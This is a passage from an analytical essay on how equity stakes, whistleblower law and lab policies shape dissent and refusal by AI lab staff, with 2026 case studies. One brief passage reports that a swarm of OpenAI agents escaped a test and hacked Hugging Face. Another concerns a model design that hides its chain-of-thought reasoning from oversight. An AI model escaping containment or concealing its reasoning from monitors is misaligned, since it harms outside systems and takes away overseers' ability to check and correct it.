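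These laws all require proof of why the company acted. Employers seldom say they are dismissing someone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it fired the staff for mishandling sensitive information, which they call a pretext. Under the federal bill, an employee would have to show only that her report contributed to the decision. California goes further for some whistleblowers by presuming retaliation if the employer punishes them within 90 days of their report, but the employer can rebut the presumption with a legitimate reason or avoid it by waiting until the 90 days have passed.

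Even an employee who wins might not recover her shares. The federal bill promises reinstatement, twice the back pay owed, and damages, but it doesn't mention equity. Suppose an engineer earns $300,000 a year in cash and has $6m in unvested shares that vest evenly over three years. Her employer fires her illegally, and she wins two years later. By then she has missed

2 × $0.3m + 2 × $2m = $4.6m.

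If the court leaves her shares out of both back pay and damages, she receives 2 × $0.6m = $1.2m, about a quarter of her loss. If it counts them as back pay, she receives $9.2m. Courts have sometimes awarded lost equity, but Gitau and colleagues describe the case law as thin and contested, partly because judges regard the value of such shares as speculative. A stock market listing should weaken that objection, since it makes the share price public.

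One proposal would add equity to the bill's definition of back pay. Another, from Sayidali and colleagues, would expressly list equity clawbacks as a form of retaliation. The clawback provision would mainly help people with vested shares. The engineer in the example needs the broader definition of back pay, or an early order returning her to work during the case so that her shares keep vesting.

### Refusing the work

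Most of these laws protect someone who passes on information. An employee who simply declines an assignment has much less protection, as the table shows.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | Does it cover refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone | Possible securities violations, to the SEC | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | Staff of listed companies and their contractors | Shareholder fraud and related offences | Not expressly |
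| California's general whistleblower law | Employees | Suspected lawbreaking | Yes, if the work would break the law |
| SB 53 | Staff responsible for critical safety risks | Breaches of SB 53 and catastrophic dangers | No |
| New York's whistleblower law | Employees, former employees and some contractors | Lawbreaking, or a substantial and specific public danger | Yes, in both cases |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors, shareholders and others | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Not as such |
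| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Employees and contractors, current and former | Breaches of federal law, security lapses and mishandled dangers | No |

New York offers employees the most protection. Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* notes that New York protects reports of serious public dangers, while California focuses on illegal acts. The New York statute also protects an employee who objects to or refuses to take part in a practice she reasonably believes poses such a danger. An engineer in a lab's New York office could therefore have a legal claim if her employer fired her for refusing to work on a model, while a colleague in San Francisco who refused the same task might have none.

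California's SB 53 may indirectly help a lab employee in San Francisco who refuses an order. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If managers ordered staff to release a model in breach of that framework, doing so could be unlawful, and the state's general whistleblower law protects people who refuse to take part in lawbreaking. But each company writes its own framework and can loosen it if it publishes the change and its reasons.

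Staff who refuse work together have only limited legal protection. The National Labor Relations Act protects non-supervisory staff who act together over their own pay and working conditions, but it may not cover a protest about what a product might do to the public. It also generally doesn't protect partial strikes, so a lab could lawfully fire a team that kept drawing its salary while declining to work on one training run, even where the Act might have protected a complete walkout.

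British law, which is relevant to Google DeepMind's staff in London, protects an employee who takes appropriate steps to protect other people from a danger she reasonably believes to be serious and imminent. An engineer might rely on this to shut down a system that was already attacking a hospital's computers. The protection would be much harder to apply to a model that could become dangerous next year.

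Gitau and colleagues recommend that Congress protect staff who refuse an order they reasonably believe would break the law. Even this protection would not cover the typical AI safety objection, that the work is legal but should be illegal.

### What the Right to Warn letter asked for

Kokotajlo and 12 others published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024. Bullock and Arnold quote the signatories' complaint that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles, and none of the leading labs appears to have publicly adopted all four.

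| Principle | How far labs have met it |
|---|---|
| No ban on criticism about risks, and no retaliation through vested benefits | OpenAI removed the clause from its standard papers and promised not to cancel vested units. Anthropic promised not to let such clauses block safety concerns. |
| A verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. It does not require an independent body. |
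| Freedom to raise concerns publicly while protecting trade secrets | OpenAI and Anthropic have removed some contractual barriers, but confidentiality duties remain broad. |
| No retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels fail | No leading lab is known to have accepted this. |

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have made comparable public commitments on the first principle. That doesn't prove they use forfeiture clauses. Google and Meta pay staff in listed shares, which leaves the companies less control over shares that have vested.

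The last principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because the company would have to let individual employees decide when its own reporting channels had failed. A mistaken employee could expose trade secrets or instructions for misusing a model. But without the principle, an employee whose managers and regulators ignore her can publish her evidence only by breaking her contract.

The letter also offered less protection to people with large unvested stakes. Its first principle protects "any vested economic benefit", which was the obvious priority a few weeks after OpenAI's exit papers became public. A company could comply with that wording and still give a critic no new shares, or end her vesting by dismissing her on other grounds. The letter asked for the right to warn, and none of its principles covers an employee who refuses to do the work but says nothing in public.

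## What research on share pay finds about quitting and whistleblowing

The law protects unvested shares only weakly, so it matters how strongly they influence the people who hold them. Economists studying ordinary companies have found fairly strong evidence that unvested shares delay resignations. The evidence that shares keep people silent is weaker, and hardly any of it concerns refusing to do the work.

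### Whether unvested shares hold people in their jobs

Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep (2018), in *The Option to Quit*, tracked turnover at companies that had made large option grants to ordinary staff. In the first three years, before the options had fully vested, departures fell by about 2% of the workforce a year. In the fourth year, 87% of the three-year reduction reversed. At a company with 1,000 employees, about 60 fewer people than usual would leave over the first three years, and about 52 more than usual in the fourth.

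Departures fell only where the stock market had done well since the grant, which made the options worth something. This suggests that the options themselves kept people from leaving, because a company that was just a better employer should have kept its staff in a falling market too. The study counts departures by workplace, so it can't show that the people who left in the fourth year were the ones whose options had just vested.

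*Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options* (Gong, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) used data on individual employees and found that the rate at which option owners quit rose by 88% to 239% shortly after a vesting date. If 1% of them would normally quit in a given month, about 1.9% to 3.4% would quit in a month just after vesting. The increase appeared only in voluntary departures, and it was larger when the options were worth more. But employees who waited for their options to vest delayed leaving by only three to five months.

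A delay of that length hardly matters over a career, but in a dispute about a model that the company will release next month, it has the same effect as staying for good. Vesting at AI labs also tends to be smoother than in these studies. If a $6m grant vested monthly over four years, as OpenAI's old units did, the employee would receive $125,000 a month. She would never wait long for the next instalment but would always have another to lose, so there would be no obvious day to leave.

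The largest effect is among chief executives. Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2018), in *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity*, studied 723 companies that dropped the vesting periods on their options because of a change in accounting rules. Their chief executives could then keep 33% more options if they left, and the rate of voluntary departures rose from 5% to 21%. The timing depended on when each company's financial year ended, which had little to do with whether its chief executive wanted to leave. Chief executives have stakes similar in size to those of senior lab staff. But many are near retirement and can stop working once they can keep the options, so a researcher in her thirties might respond less.

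Companies seem to count on share pay to retain staff when they decide how much to grant. Some American courts will stop a person from joining a rival if the new job would inevitably lead her to disclose trade secrets. Lie and Que (2020), in *On the Use of Option Grants as a Retention Tool*, found that between 1992 and 2005 companies cut option grants to ordinary staff after their state's courts adopted this doctrine, and raised them again in Florida, Michigan and Texas after those states abandoned it. The cuts were deeper at companies that spent heavily on research or had rivals nearby. San Francisco's AI labs fit both descriptions, and California bars most non-compete agreements, so the wish to keep staff from joining rivals could explain much of the size of their grants.

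### What people do once they can sell

If the independence view is right, cash should make it easier for people to leave their jobs. *Going Entrepreneurial?*, a U.S. Census Bureau working paper (2017), offers some support. Using data that match employees with employers, it found that a successful stock market listing leads more staff to leave for start-ups but does not change departures to established companies. The paper's explanation is that many employees with stock grants had become rich enough to tolerate the risk of a start-up. If the listing had merely made the company a worse place to work, departures to established companies should have risen too.

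Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) compared inventors at companies that listed with inventors at companies that filed to list and then withdrew. It used swings in the Nasdaq index to separate the effect of listing from existing differences between companies that list and companies that don't. Skilled inventors left the companies that listed, and the inventors who stayed became less productive. Those who left may have done so because they had money, or because a listed company gave them duller work.

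Both studies measured departures and did not record whether anyone had objected. They make it more plausible that staff with secured wealth will take career risks, but most people who leave to found a company are not protesting.

### Options and silence at companies that misreported

The study closest to the deterrence view is Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*. Companies that misreport their finances usually do so to push up the share price, so an employee with options gains while the misreporting continues and loses when somebody exposes it. The study covered 784 cases at 663 companies that shareholders sued between 1996 and 2011. It compared the options these companies granted to ordinary staff with those granted at companies that had faced no allegation. Posner (2016), a summary on a law firm's blog, gives the averages.

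| Companies and period | Options granted to ordinary staff, as a share of all company stock |
|---|---|
| Companies with no allegation | 1.62% |
| Accused companies, before the misreporting | 2.17% |
| Accused companies, during it | 2.49% |
| Accused companies, after exposure | 1.67% |
| During it, where an employee blew the whistle | 1.37% |
| During it, where no employee did | 2.44% |

The main result is in the last two rows. Misreporting companies without an employee whistleblower had granted 78% more options than those with one. Their staff also held more options from earlier grants, equal to 6.14% of the company's stock, compared with 3.47%. The figures for new grants are below the 2.49% average in both groups, so they presumably come from a slightly different sample.

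Shivaram Rajgopal, one of the three researchers, says in AthensCEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016) that even a small increase in share-based pay can make an employee less likely to report wrongdoing. But the paper itself calls its evidence "circumstantial", because the researchers could not observe why anyone spoke or stayed silent. In a published discussion of the paper, Sloan (2016) agreed and found the evidence "puzzling in several respects".

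The table shows that the accused companies were already more generous than the others before the misreporting began. The gap was 0.87 percentage points during the misreporting, but 0.55 of that existed beforehand, so most of it cannot have been payment for silence about the misreporting. Retention is also a plausible motive for the rest, given what Lie and Que found.

Morris (2017), in *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They're Committing Fraud*, reports that only about 10% of these companies had a whistleblower, which would be some 66 companies. Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management*, conclude that monitors pay more attention to a company's financial reporting when its ordinary staff receive large grants. If outside monitors then expose the problem before an employee does, companies with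 large grants will have fewer employee whistleblowers even if the options discouraged nobody from reporting.

The study could also understate the effect. Morris points out that it includes only companies that got caught, and a company where everyone kept quiet because of their options might never have entered the data. On balance, the study makes the deterrence view more likely but doesn't establish how strong the deterrence is. It also doesn't separate vested from unvested options, so it can't show whether people were protecting the price of shares they already owned or waiting for more options to vest.

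### Buying one person's silence

Giving options to the whole workforce is an expensive way to keep a secret that only a few people know. *Whistle-Blowing and Incentives in Firms* (Friebel and Guriev, 2012) analyses a cheaper way, which is to pay off someone who has evidence. In the model, a top manager wants to overstate the company's earnings, and a division manager may have evidence of it. The division manager is more likely to have that evidence when his own division has done badly. Top management may then bribe him to stay quiet, so he gains something from a bad year.

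In an invented example, a division manager earns a $100,000 bonus if his division does well, and hard work raises the chance of that from 40% to 80%. Working hard is then worth 0.4 × $100,000 = $40,000 to him. If he would get $50,000 in hush money in a bad year, working hard is worth only 0.4 × ($100,000 − $50,000) = $20,000, so the possibility of whistleblowing halves his financial incentive to work hard.

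The model is mainly about this loss of effort, and it can't show how often companies strike such bargains. At an AI lab, the equivalent would be a generous new grant to a researcher who had found a serious flaw in an AI model. It would be very hard to distinguish from an ordinary retention grant, perhaps even for the recipient.

### Whether rewards bring people forward

If financial incentives can keep people quiet, they should also be able to encourage people to speak up. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles on each fraud to find out who had first exposed it. Someone other than the company's management did so in 152 cases. Employees accounted for 17% of those cases, ahead of auditors and far ahead of the SEC.

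American law gives a person who exposes fraud against the government 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. These rewards are most often available in health care, because the government pays for much of the country's care. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% elsewhere. Two of these employees collected $35m each, and a third collected $70m.

Dyck and colleagues checked whether some other feature of health care explained the difference. Employees in regulated industries generally were no more likely to speak up, and flatter hierarchies did not explain it either. The sample is small, since the percentages imply only about nine employee whistleblowers among 22 health-care frauds. But the gap between health care and other industries is wide, and it is the best evidence from real cases that a large payment changes who comes forward.

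The same cases show how much whistleblowers can lose. Ten of the 27 employees hid their identity, according to the main text (the introduction gives a higher share). About 14 of the other 17 said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. These employees had decided that speaking was worth it, so the average employee could probably expect worse.

Shareholders also lost about 20% on average in the two days around the exposure. An employee with $14m in shares would lose $2.8m, twice the loss assumed earlier for the risk evaluator whose warning halts a release. Options can lose a much larger proportion of their value. An option to buy at $20 gives a gain of $10 when the share trades at $30, but only $4 after a 20% fall, a loss of 60%. Anthropic's options have such low purchase prices that their value would fall roughly in line with the shares.

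Dyck and colleagues also found that people with money invested in a company were not the ones who exposed its frauds. The result was the same when they counted staff at companies with large average option holdings as investors. This is only mild evidence against the argument that share pay makes staff careful, because the test grouped those employees with shareholders, analysts and auditors, which could hide an effect on the employees themselves.

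They also found no effect from the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, though they had only about two years of data after it passed. In a laboratory experiment by Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, legal protection led to more reports, but some of the extra reports were false, which gave prosecutors less reason to investigate any report. Stricter conditions for protection reduced this problem.

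### Experiments on money and conscience

Experiments can vary a person's pay while holding the wrongdoing constant, which studies of company records can't do. Rose, Brink and Norman (2018), in *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions*, compared managers paid in restricted stock with managers paid in stock they could freely sell. Restricted stock made managers more likely to blow the whistle when a large reward was on offer, but it could undermine reporting when there was no such reward. AI lab staff mostly face the second situation, since reporting a lawful but dangerous model earns no reward.

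Scheetz, Wall and Wilson, in *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, come closest to testing the value at risk directly. They gave 211 people who had received stock options a story about a department manager whose superior was disguising expenses as assets. Options made up about 80% of the manager's yearly pay. The first quarter of them vested either the next day or after four years, depending on the version of the story. The company's shares traded at $30, and the options let the manager buy them at $20 in some versions and $40 in others. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to report the superior through an anonymous website.

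People about to receive valuable options were the most willing, with an average of 6.04, the opposite of what a simple version of the deterrence view would predict. The researchers suggest that people who will soon receive something valuable want to stop the damage to the company quickly. Option holders as a whole averaged 5.69, compared with 5.85 in a separate group that received no options in the story, and the difference was too small to rule out chance.

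This finding is tentative for several reasons. The participants predicted their own behaviour, and the anonymous website removed much of the risk of retaliation. The paper is a conference draft marked as under substantial revision, and its main tests looked for an effect in only one direction. More than half of the comparison group had also held stock options at some point.

Of the participants whose options were about to vest, 65% said they would sell their stock if they discovered the fraud, and 85% of people asked recognised this as insider trading. Anthropic's requirement that staff eventually sell through plans set up in advance should make such sales harder.

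Whether payment weakens the wish to do right is less settled. In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017) ran an experiment in which law-breaking helped a firm at the public's expense. Rewards made employees significantly more likely to report it and did little to weaken their concern for what other people would think. In another experiment, described by NC State (2015), a higher reward brought more reports from people who had been offered money at the start but had little effect on those who hadn't. The researchers inferred that the first offer had turned reporting into an economic decision.

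The second result fits the conviction view, since people who see objecting as a matter of conscience may respond little to the sums involved. But experimenters can't put $10m at stake, and someone who ignores a small payment may still respond to $10m.

Large rewards for whistleblowers could also lead managers to withhold safety problems from their staff. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a model in which a manager who discovers a safety flaw decides whether to tell a worker who could fix it. If the reward for reporting the flaw outside the company is too high, the manager doesn't tell the worker. If this happened at an AI lab, fewer people would know enough to object.

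### Workers and managers as allies

In November 2023 OpenAI's staff sided with a manager against the board. Marco Pagano and Paolo Volpin's *Managers, Workers, and Corporate Control* (2005) models a similar alliance, between workers and managers who both fear a takeover. The managers own few of the company's shares but enjoy running it, so they give workers generous long-term contracts that make the company less attractive to a buyer. To keep their high wages, the workers help fight off a bid by lobbying against it or refusing to sell their own shares.

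Part of this model fits OpenAI well. Altman had told the US Senate that he had no equity in the company, and its staff were extremely well paid. But in the model, workers side with managers against outside investors, while at OpenAI the investors, like the staff, wanted Altman back.

Large shareholdings could break the alliance that Pagano and Volpin describe. If a buyer offered double the market price, an employee with $10m in shares would gain $10m by accepting, which could easily outweigh her fears for her salary. Share pay would then tie staff to whoever seemed likely to raise the price, which in November 2023 was the chief executive. Because the model is theoretical, we can't use it to judge which motive was stronger, but it shows that workers can have a financial reason to defend management even if they own no shares.

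### How far the findings carry over to AI labs

Employees who discover fraud may report it to avoid legal liability, a reason that most AI lab staff lack. Dyck and colleagues found signs of this motive in about six of the 17 cases with a named whistleblower. An engineer who helps to train a dangerous but lawful model has no such liability to avoid and no reward to collect. She is also less sure of being right, because she is judging a risk rather than reporting a breach of a known rule. This suggests that shares could deter people from speaking up about risk more easily than about fraud. However, the engineer can raise a risk without accusing her colleagues of a crime, which may make retaliation less likely.

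Dyck and colleagues classed an average option holding of $6,699 per employee as large because three-quarters of companies fell below it. The average stake at Anthropic, excluding the co-founders, may be around $18m, which is well over a thousand times as much even after inflation. The effects can't simply be scaled up. A $6,699 stake can make an employee a little more cautious, but selling it will never free her from needing a job, whereas selling $18m in shares will. We can therefore learn little from the studies of ordinary staff about the independence view at such sums. The study of chief executives is closer to this case, and it found that executives left much more readily once they could take more of their options with them.

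Refusing work also carries different risks from whistleblowing. More than a third of the employees who exposed frauds stayed anonymous, but a manager always knows who has declined an assignment. One person's refusal is unlikely to cause a fall in the share price as large as the 20% that followed the exposure of a fraud. Someone who refuses therefore has less reason than a whistleblower to worry about the share price, but more reason to worry that she will lose her unvested shares if her manager reacts badly. None of these studies covered people refusing to do their work.

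The retention findings may even imply that large unvested stakes increase dissent inside the company, including refusals, while reducing protest resignations. An employee who would have resigned in protest may instead stay another four months for her shares to vest. She may keep quiet until then, but she may also argue with her managers or decline work she objects to, which she could not do after leaving.

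OpenAI's share sale of October 2025 would allow a better test, because the two-year holding rule let some employees sell for millions of dollars but excluded colleagues who had joined slightly later. The two groups probably had similar jobs and opinions. If those who could sell objected to or refused work more often over the following year, cash would be the likely reason. Researchers would need the company's records of internal objections, which OpenAI has not published.

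## Dissent by lab staff with large stakes in 2026

In 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned in protest, petitioned the US government and objected to a senior executive's political donations, while both companies prepared to list their shares. These disputes are more relevant to whether large equity stakes affect lab staff's willingness to refuse than studies of option grants at ordinary companies are. They are poor tests, though, because hardly any of the people involved have said what they own.

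### A resignation two months before vesting

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that he accused both of caring more about beating their rivals than about safety. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees there must stay for six before any of their shares vest. He therefore gave up his whole Anthropic grant.

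The size of Coxon's grant is not public. If it vested evenly over four years, two more months would have earned him an eighth of it. On a hypothetical grant of $8m, that would have been $1m, with a stock market listing approaching. Employees at ordinary companies tend to wait longer than two months for options to vest, so staying would have been unremarkable. He left anyway, which is good evidence that the unvested shares did not stop him from leaving.

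His case is a weak test of how vested wealth affects dissent, because he had no vested shares in Anthropic, the company he was leaving. He did still hold OpenAI shares. If he spent about two years and eight months at OpenAI and his shares vested over four years, he had earned roughly two-thirds of his first grant. Attacking OpenAI put the price of those shares at risk, but owning them may also have made it easier to give up his Anthropic shares. We can't tell which mattered more without knowing how many OpenAI shares he held and whether he had sold any.

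Leaving early also made him more believable. Sceptics often dismiss warnings about AI as marketing meant to make the products seem more powerful, and an employee with shares would profit if the marketing worked. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," Coxon told Axios. His post had more than 115 million views within about a day.

The publicity doesn't seem to have cost his former colleagues much. Anthropic listed ten weeks later at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, although that might have been higher without the publicity.

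Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, the two Anthropic researchers who publicly backed some of Coxon's claims, may be a better test. They are senior, so they probably had a lot of unvested shares, and they spoke while the company was preparing to go public. Both kept their jobs. But firing them that week, amid worldwide press coverage, would have made Anthropic look terrible, and someone who said the same things in a quiet month would not have had that protection.

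### The Pacing the Frontier petition

In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff at several leading AI companies then signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI so that safety research could catch up. KJZZ reports that over a thousand people signed it.

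Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher who coined the term "pacing", later counted 1,386 signatories, herself included, according to thezvi, an AI newsletter. She guessed this was 8% to 10% of all staff at the frontier labs, which implies about 14,000 to 17,000 people in total. The percentage depends heavily on whom she counted as staff.

Staff probably risked little by signing. Suppose a government slowdown would cut the value of a $10m stake by 20%, or $2m, and one more signature raised the chance of a slowdown by one in 100,000. Signing would then cost the holder $20 on average. The main risk was annoying their employer, and that risk was small because OpenAI and Anthropic backed the aim. The companies' chief executives, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, publicly endorsed pacing in September. Staff who signed in July without knowing how their managers would react took a bigger risk than those who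 signed later.

About 97% of staff signed OpenAI's letter of November 2023, which seemed likely to rescue the value of their shares, but perhaps a tenth signed this petition, which might lower it. We would expect this difference if shares encourage only dissent that protects their price, but the comparison is unfair. In 2023 the staff of a single company faced an emergency that threatened their jobs within days, and they could see which colleagues had signed. The 2026 petition went to people at several companies, many of whom may have disagreed with it or never considered it.

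The petition shows that people can hold shares in an AI lab and still publicly ask the government to slow the industry down, but not how many would have done so if their employers had been hostile.

### The dispute over Greg Brockman's donations

OpenAI's staff were arguing with their leaders about politics before the Hugging Face hack. In 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25m to Leading the Future, which supports candidates who oppose tight regulation of AI. The group is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise unlimited sums to influence elections. It said the couple would give another $25m in 2026.

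Employees objected to the donation and to some of OpenAI's own lobbying. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* describes a tense meeting in May where employees pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to explain the company's relationship with the super PAC. On 1 June OpenAI published a post saying that no outside political group spoke for it. Two technical employees, Jason Wolfe and Shantanu Jain, welcomed the post under their own names, and Wolfe added that he disliked a lot of what he had heard about Leading the Future.

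Ten days after the post, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He said he had no plans to give more. According to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, Brockman never announced the change publicly, and it came out only when The New York Times obtained the message in September.

Lovely, who drew on internal Slack messages, says the employees forced Brockman to back down. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, says pressure from inside and outside OpenAI changed his mind, though it has an interest in saying so.

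The competing account is that Brockman had doubts of his own. In a May interview he said he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions. The timing gives this some support. Leading the Future told The New York Times in February that the second $25m would arrive by the end of March, but the payment missed that deadline, weeks before the tense meeting with Lehane. Staff may already have been complaining, though. Brockman's message mentions the effect on his colleagues, so their objections probably contributed to the late payment's cancellation.

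The objectors risked little. OpenAI could have dismissed them or excluded them from the share sale that followed in August, but there is no sign that it did either. Their request also cost the company nothing, because the donation was Brockman's own money.

Still, their financial interest lay mostly on Brockman's side. Business Standard's *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) notes that federal rules could hurt the industry's profits by slowing the release of new models. Staff who wanted stricter rules were therefore arguing for something that could lower the value of their shares. They seem to have had some success here too. After employees criticised OpenAI's support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, the company withdrew its support and endorsed a much stronger bill, according to Transformer.

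*OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that in July seven current employees went further and gave more than $215,000 to the Guardrails Alliance. That averages about $31,000 each, or 0.3% of the $11m that the average seller made in OpenAI's October 2025 share sale. We don't know whether any of the seven took part in the sale, but the independence view predicts dissent like theirs. Brockman's $25m was more than a hundred times their combined total, so share wealth pays for the other side as well as for dissent.

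### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. All three had openly criticised the direction of AI development while employed there. Balesni had posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

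Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper on the chain of thought, the written reasoning that many AI models produce before they answer. They wanted companies to preserve this reasoning because people can use it to check what a model is doing. In the summer of 2026, Balesni and others at OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree to avoid designs that would hide the reasoning. He discussed the idea with a board member and a senior executive.

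On 1 September The Information claimed that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of the investigation. Security staff asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher. About a week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

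OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a public statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company cites "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what they had described, and denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason it parted ways with them.

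The three call these reasons a pretext. Balesni said he believed OpenAI had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, was investigating the Hugging Face hack. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the investigation, and Greenblatt was working on it. Talking to Greenblatt was therefore part of Korbak's job, although OpenAI may reasonably have objected to where and how they talked.

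Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. The spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company objected to.

The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right. OpenAI had tolerated much public criticism from these researchers, which makes it less likely that they lost their jobs over their opinions alone. But it has not said publicly what the larger breach was, and the three say they received no written explanation. Balesni says a manager told him on his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. If that is accurate, OpenAI punished him for using at least one of the ways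 safety staff raise concerns, even if it regarded this as a security matter.

### What the three researchers stood to lose

The value of the three employees' shares and their exit terms are not public, but a rough estimate is possible for two of them. Balesni and Korbak joined OpenAI after they wrote their 2025 paper, so each worked there for at most 21 months. If their first grants vested evenly over four years, at least 27 of the 48 months remained when OpenAI fired them, and they lost more than half of those grants.

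They had probably not been able to sell any OpenAI shares either. If OpenAI kept its two-year holding rule for the August 2026 sale, both men had joined too late to take part. That would put them in much the same position as the invented engineer at the end of her first year, when resigning felt most expensive. The deterrence view predicts that people in that position will be the quietest, but they were among OpenAI's most outspoken employees.

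That is evidence against a simple version of the deterrence view, though it comes from an unusual group. People who choose to work on AI safety are more likely than other engineers to care more about safety than about their shares. Balesni and Korbak may also have thought dismissal very unlikely, since OpenAI had until then encouraged them to speak. Their letter to the company, quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, said that staff had been able to "raise safety concerns and disagree openly". If they thought speaking up was safe, the size of their stakes would not have deterred them.

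The dismissals may have changed that belief for those who remain. If an employee with $6m in unvested shares used to think that working closely with outside safety groups carried a 1% risk of dismissal, and now thinks the risk is 5%, her expected cost has risen from $60,000 to $300,000. Whether OpenAI's grounds were fair doesn't affect her calculation if she can't tell what they were. Wang described the message to staff as "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". The three had asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with such groups. Clear rules would lower the risk for anyone who followed them.

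OpenAI faced consequences too. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman at the end of October asking him to protect whistleblowers. In November, California's attorney general sued the company over the Hugging Face hack and other incidents, alleging that its internal culture put growth before safety. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI then announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. The researchers' letter had urged OpenAI to keep its promise to use outside assessors, but the company presented the agreements as part of a commitment it had made to the White House.

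### The cases ranked by cost

The table puts the most costly dissent first. The order is a judgement, since the largest amounts are missing.

| Who dissented | What they did | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Resigned and criticised two companies | His job and his whole Anthropic grant |
| Balesni, Korbak and Wang | Criticised openly and worked with outside researchers while employed | Their jobs and all their unvested shares, though OpenAI denies that dissent was the reason |
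| Seven OpenAI employees | Funded a super PAC opposed to their president's | About $31,000 each |
| Hubinger and Marks | Backed Coxon's claims while employed | No known loss |
| OpenAI staff who objected to the donations | Complained to managers and on Slack | No known loss |
| Signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* | Asked the government to slow AI development | Very little for most of them |

Coxon comes first because he knew when he acted that he would lose his shares. The three OpenAI researchers may have lost more money than he did, but they chose to speak and did not choose to leave, so their loss is weaker evidence of what they were willing to give up.

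Far more people joined the forms of dissent that required less sacrifice. More than a thousand signed a petition, seven made a large donation, and one gave up all his shares in the company he was criticising. This is consistent with the deterrence view, but people in jobs without shares also sign petitions more readily than they resign. A salary, interesting work or a visa can also keep someone in a job.

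### No known refusals

None of these people is known to have refused assigned work. Coxon left, the petitioners appealed to the government, and the staff who disliked Brockman's donations objected to something that was not part of anyone's job. The proposal to avoid less readable models came closest to a refusal, because its supporters would presumably have been unhappy to build one. But they asked companies to agree on a limit, and none of them is reported to have declined to work on Astra.

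After the dismissals, Pamela Mishkin, who used to work at OpenAI, urged staff at every lab to think carefully about what they work on. She added that it was a great time to pace and suggested they "take a long lunch". Her remark was partly a joke, but it was one of the few public suggestions that year that staff might slow the work down themselves.

Some staff may have refused work without anyone outside the companies hearing about it. An engineer who doesn't want to work on a particular training run can ask for another project, and her manager can quickly find someone else. Neither has much reason to tell a journalist, and if the manager needs her elsewhere, he may not record why she moved. Resignations and open letters reach the public because the people who resign or sign want them to, so news reports probably overstate their share of dissent at AI labs.

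### Why silent staff are hard to count

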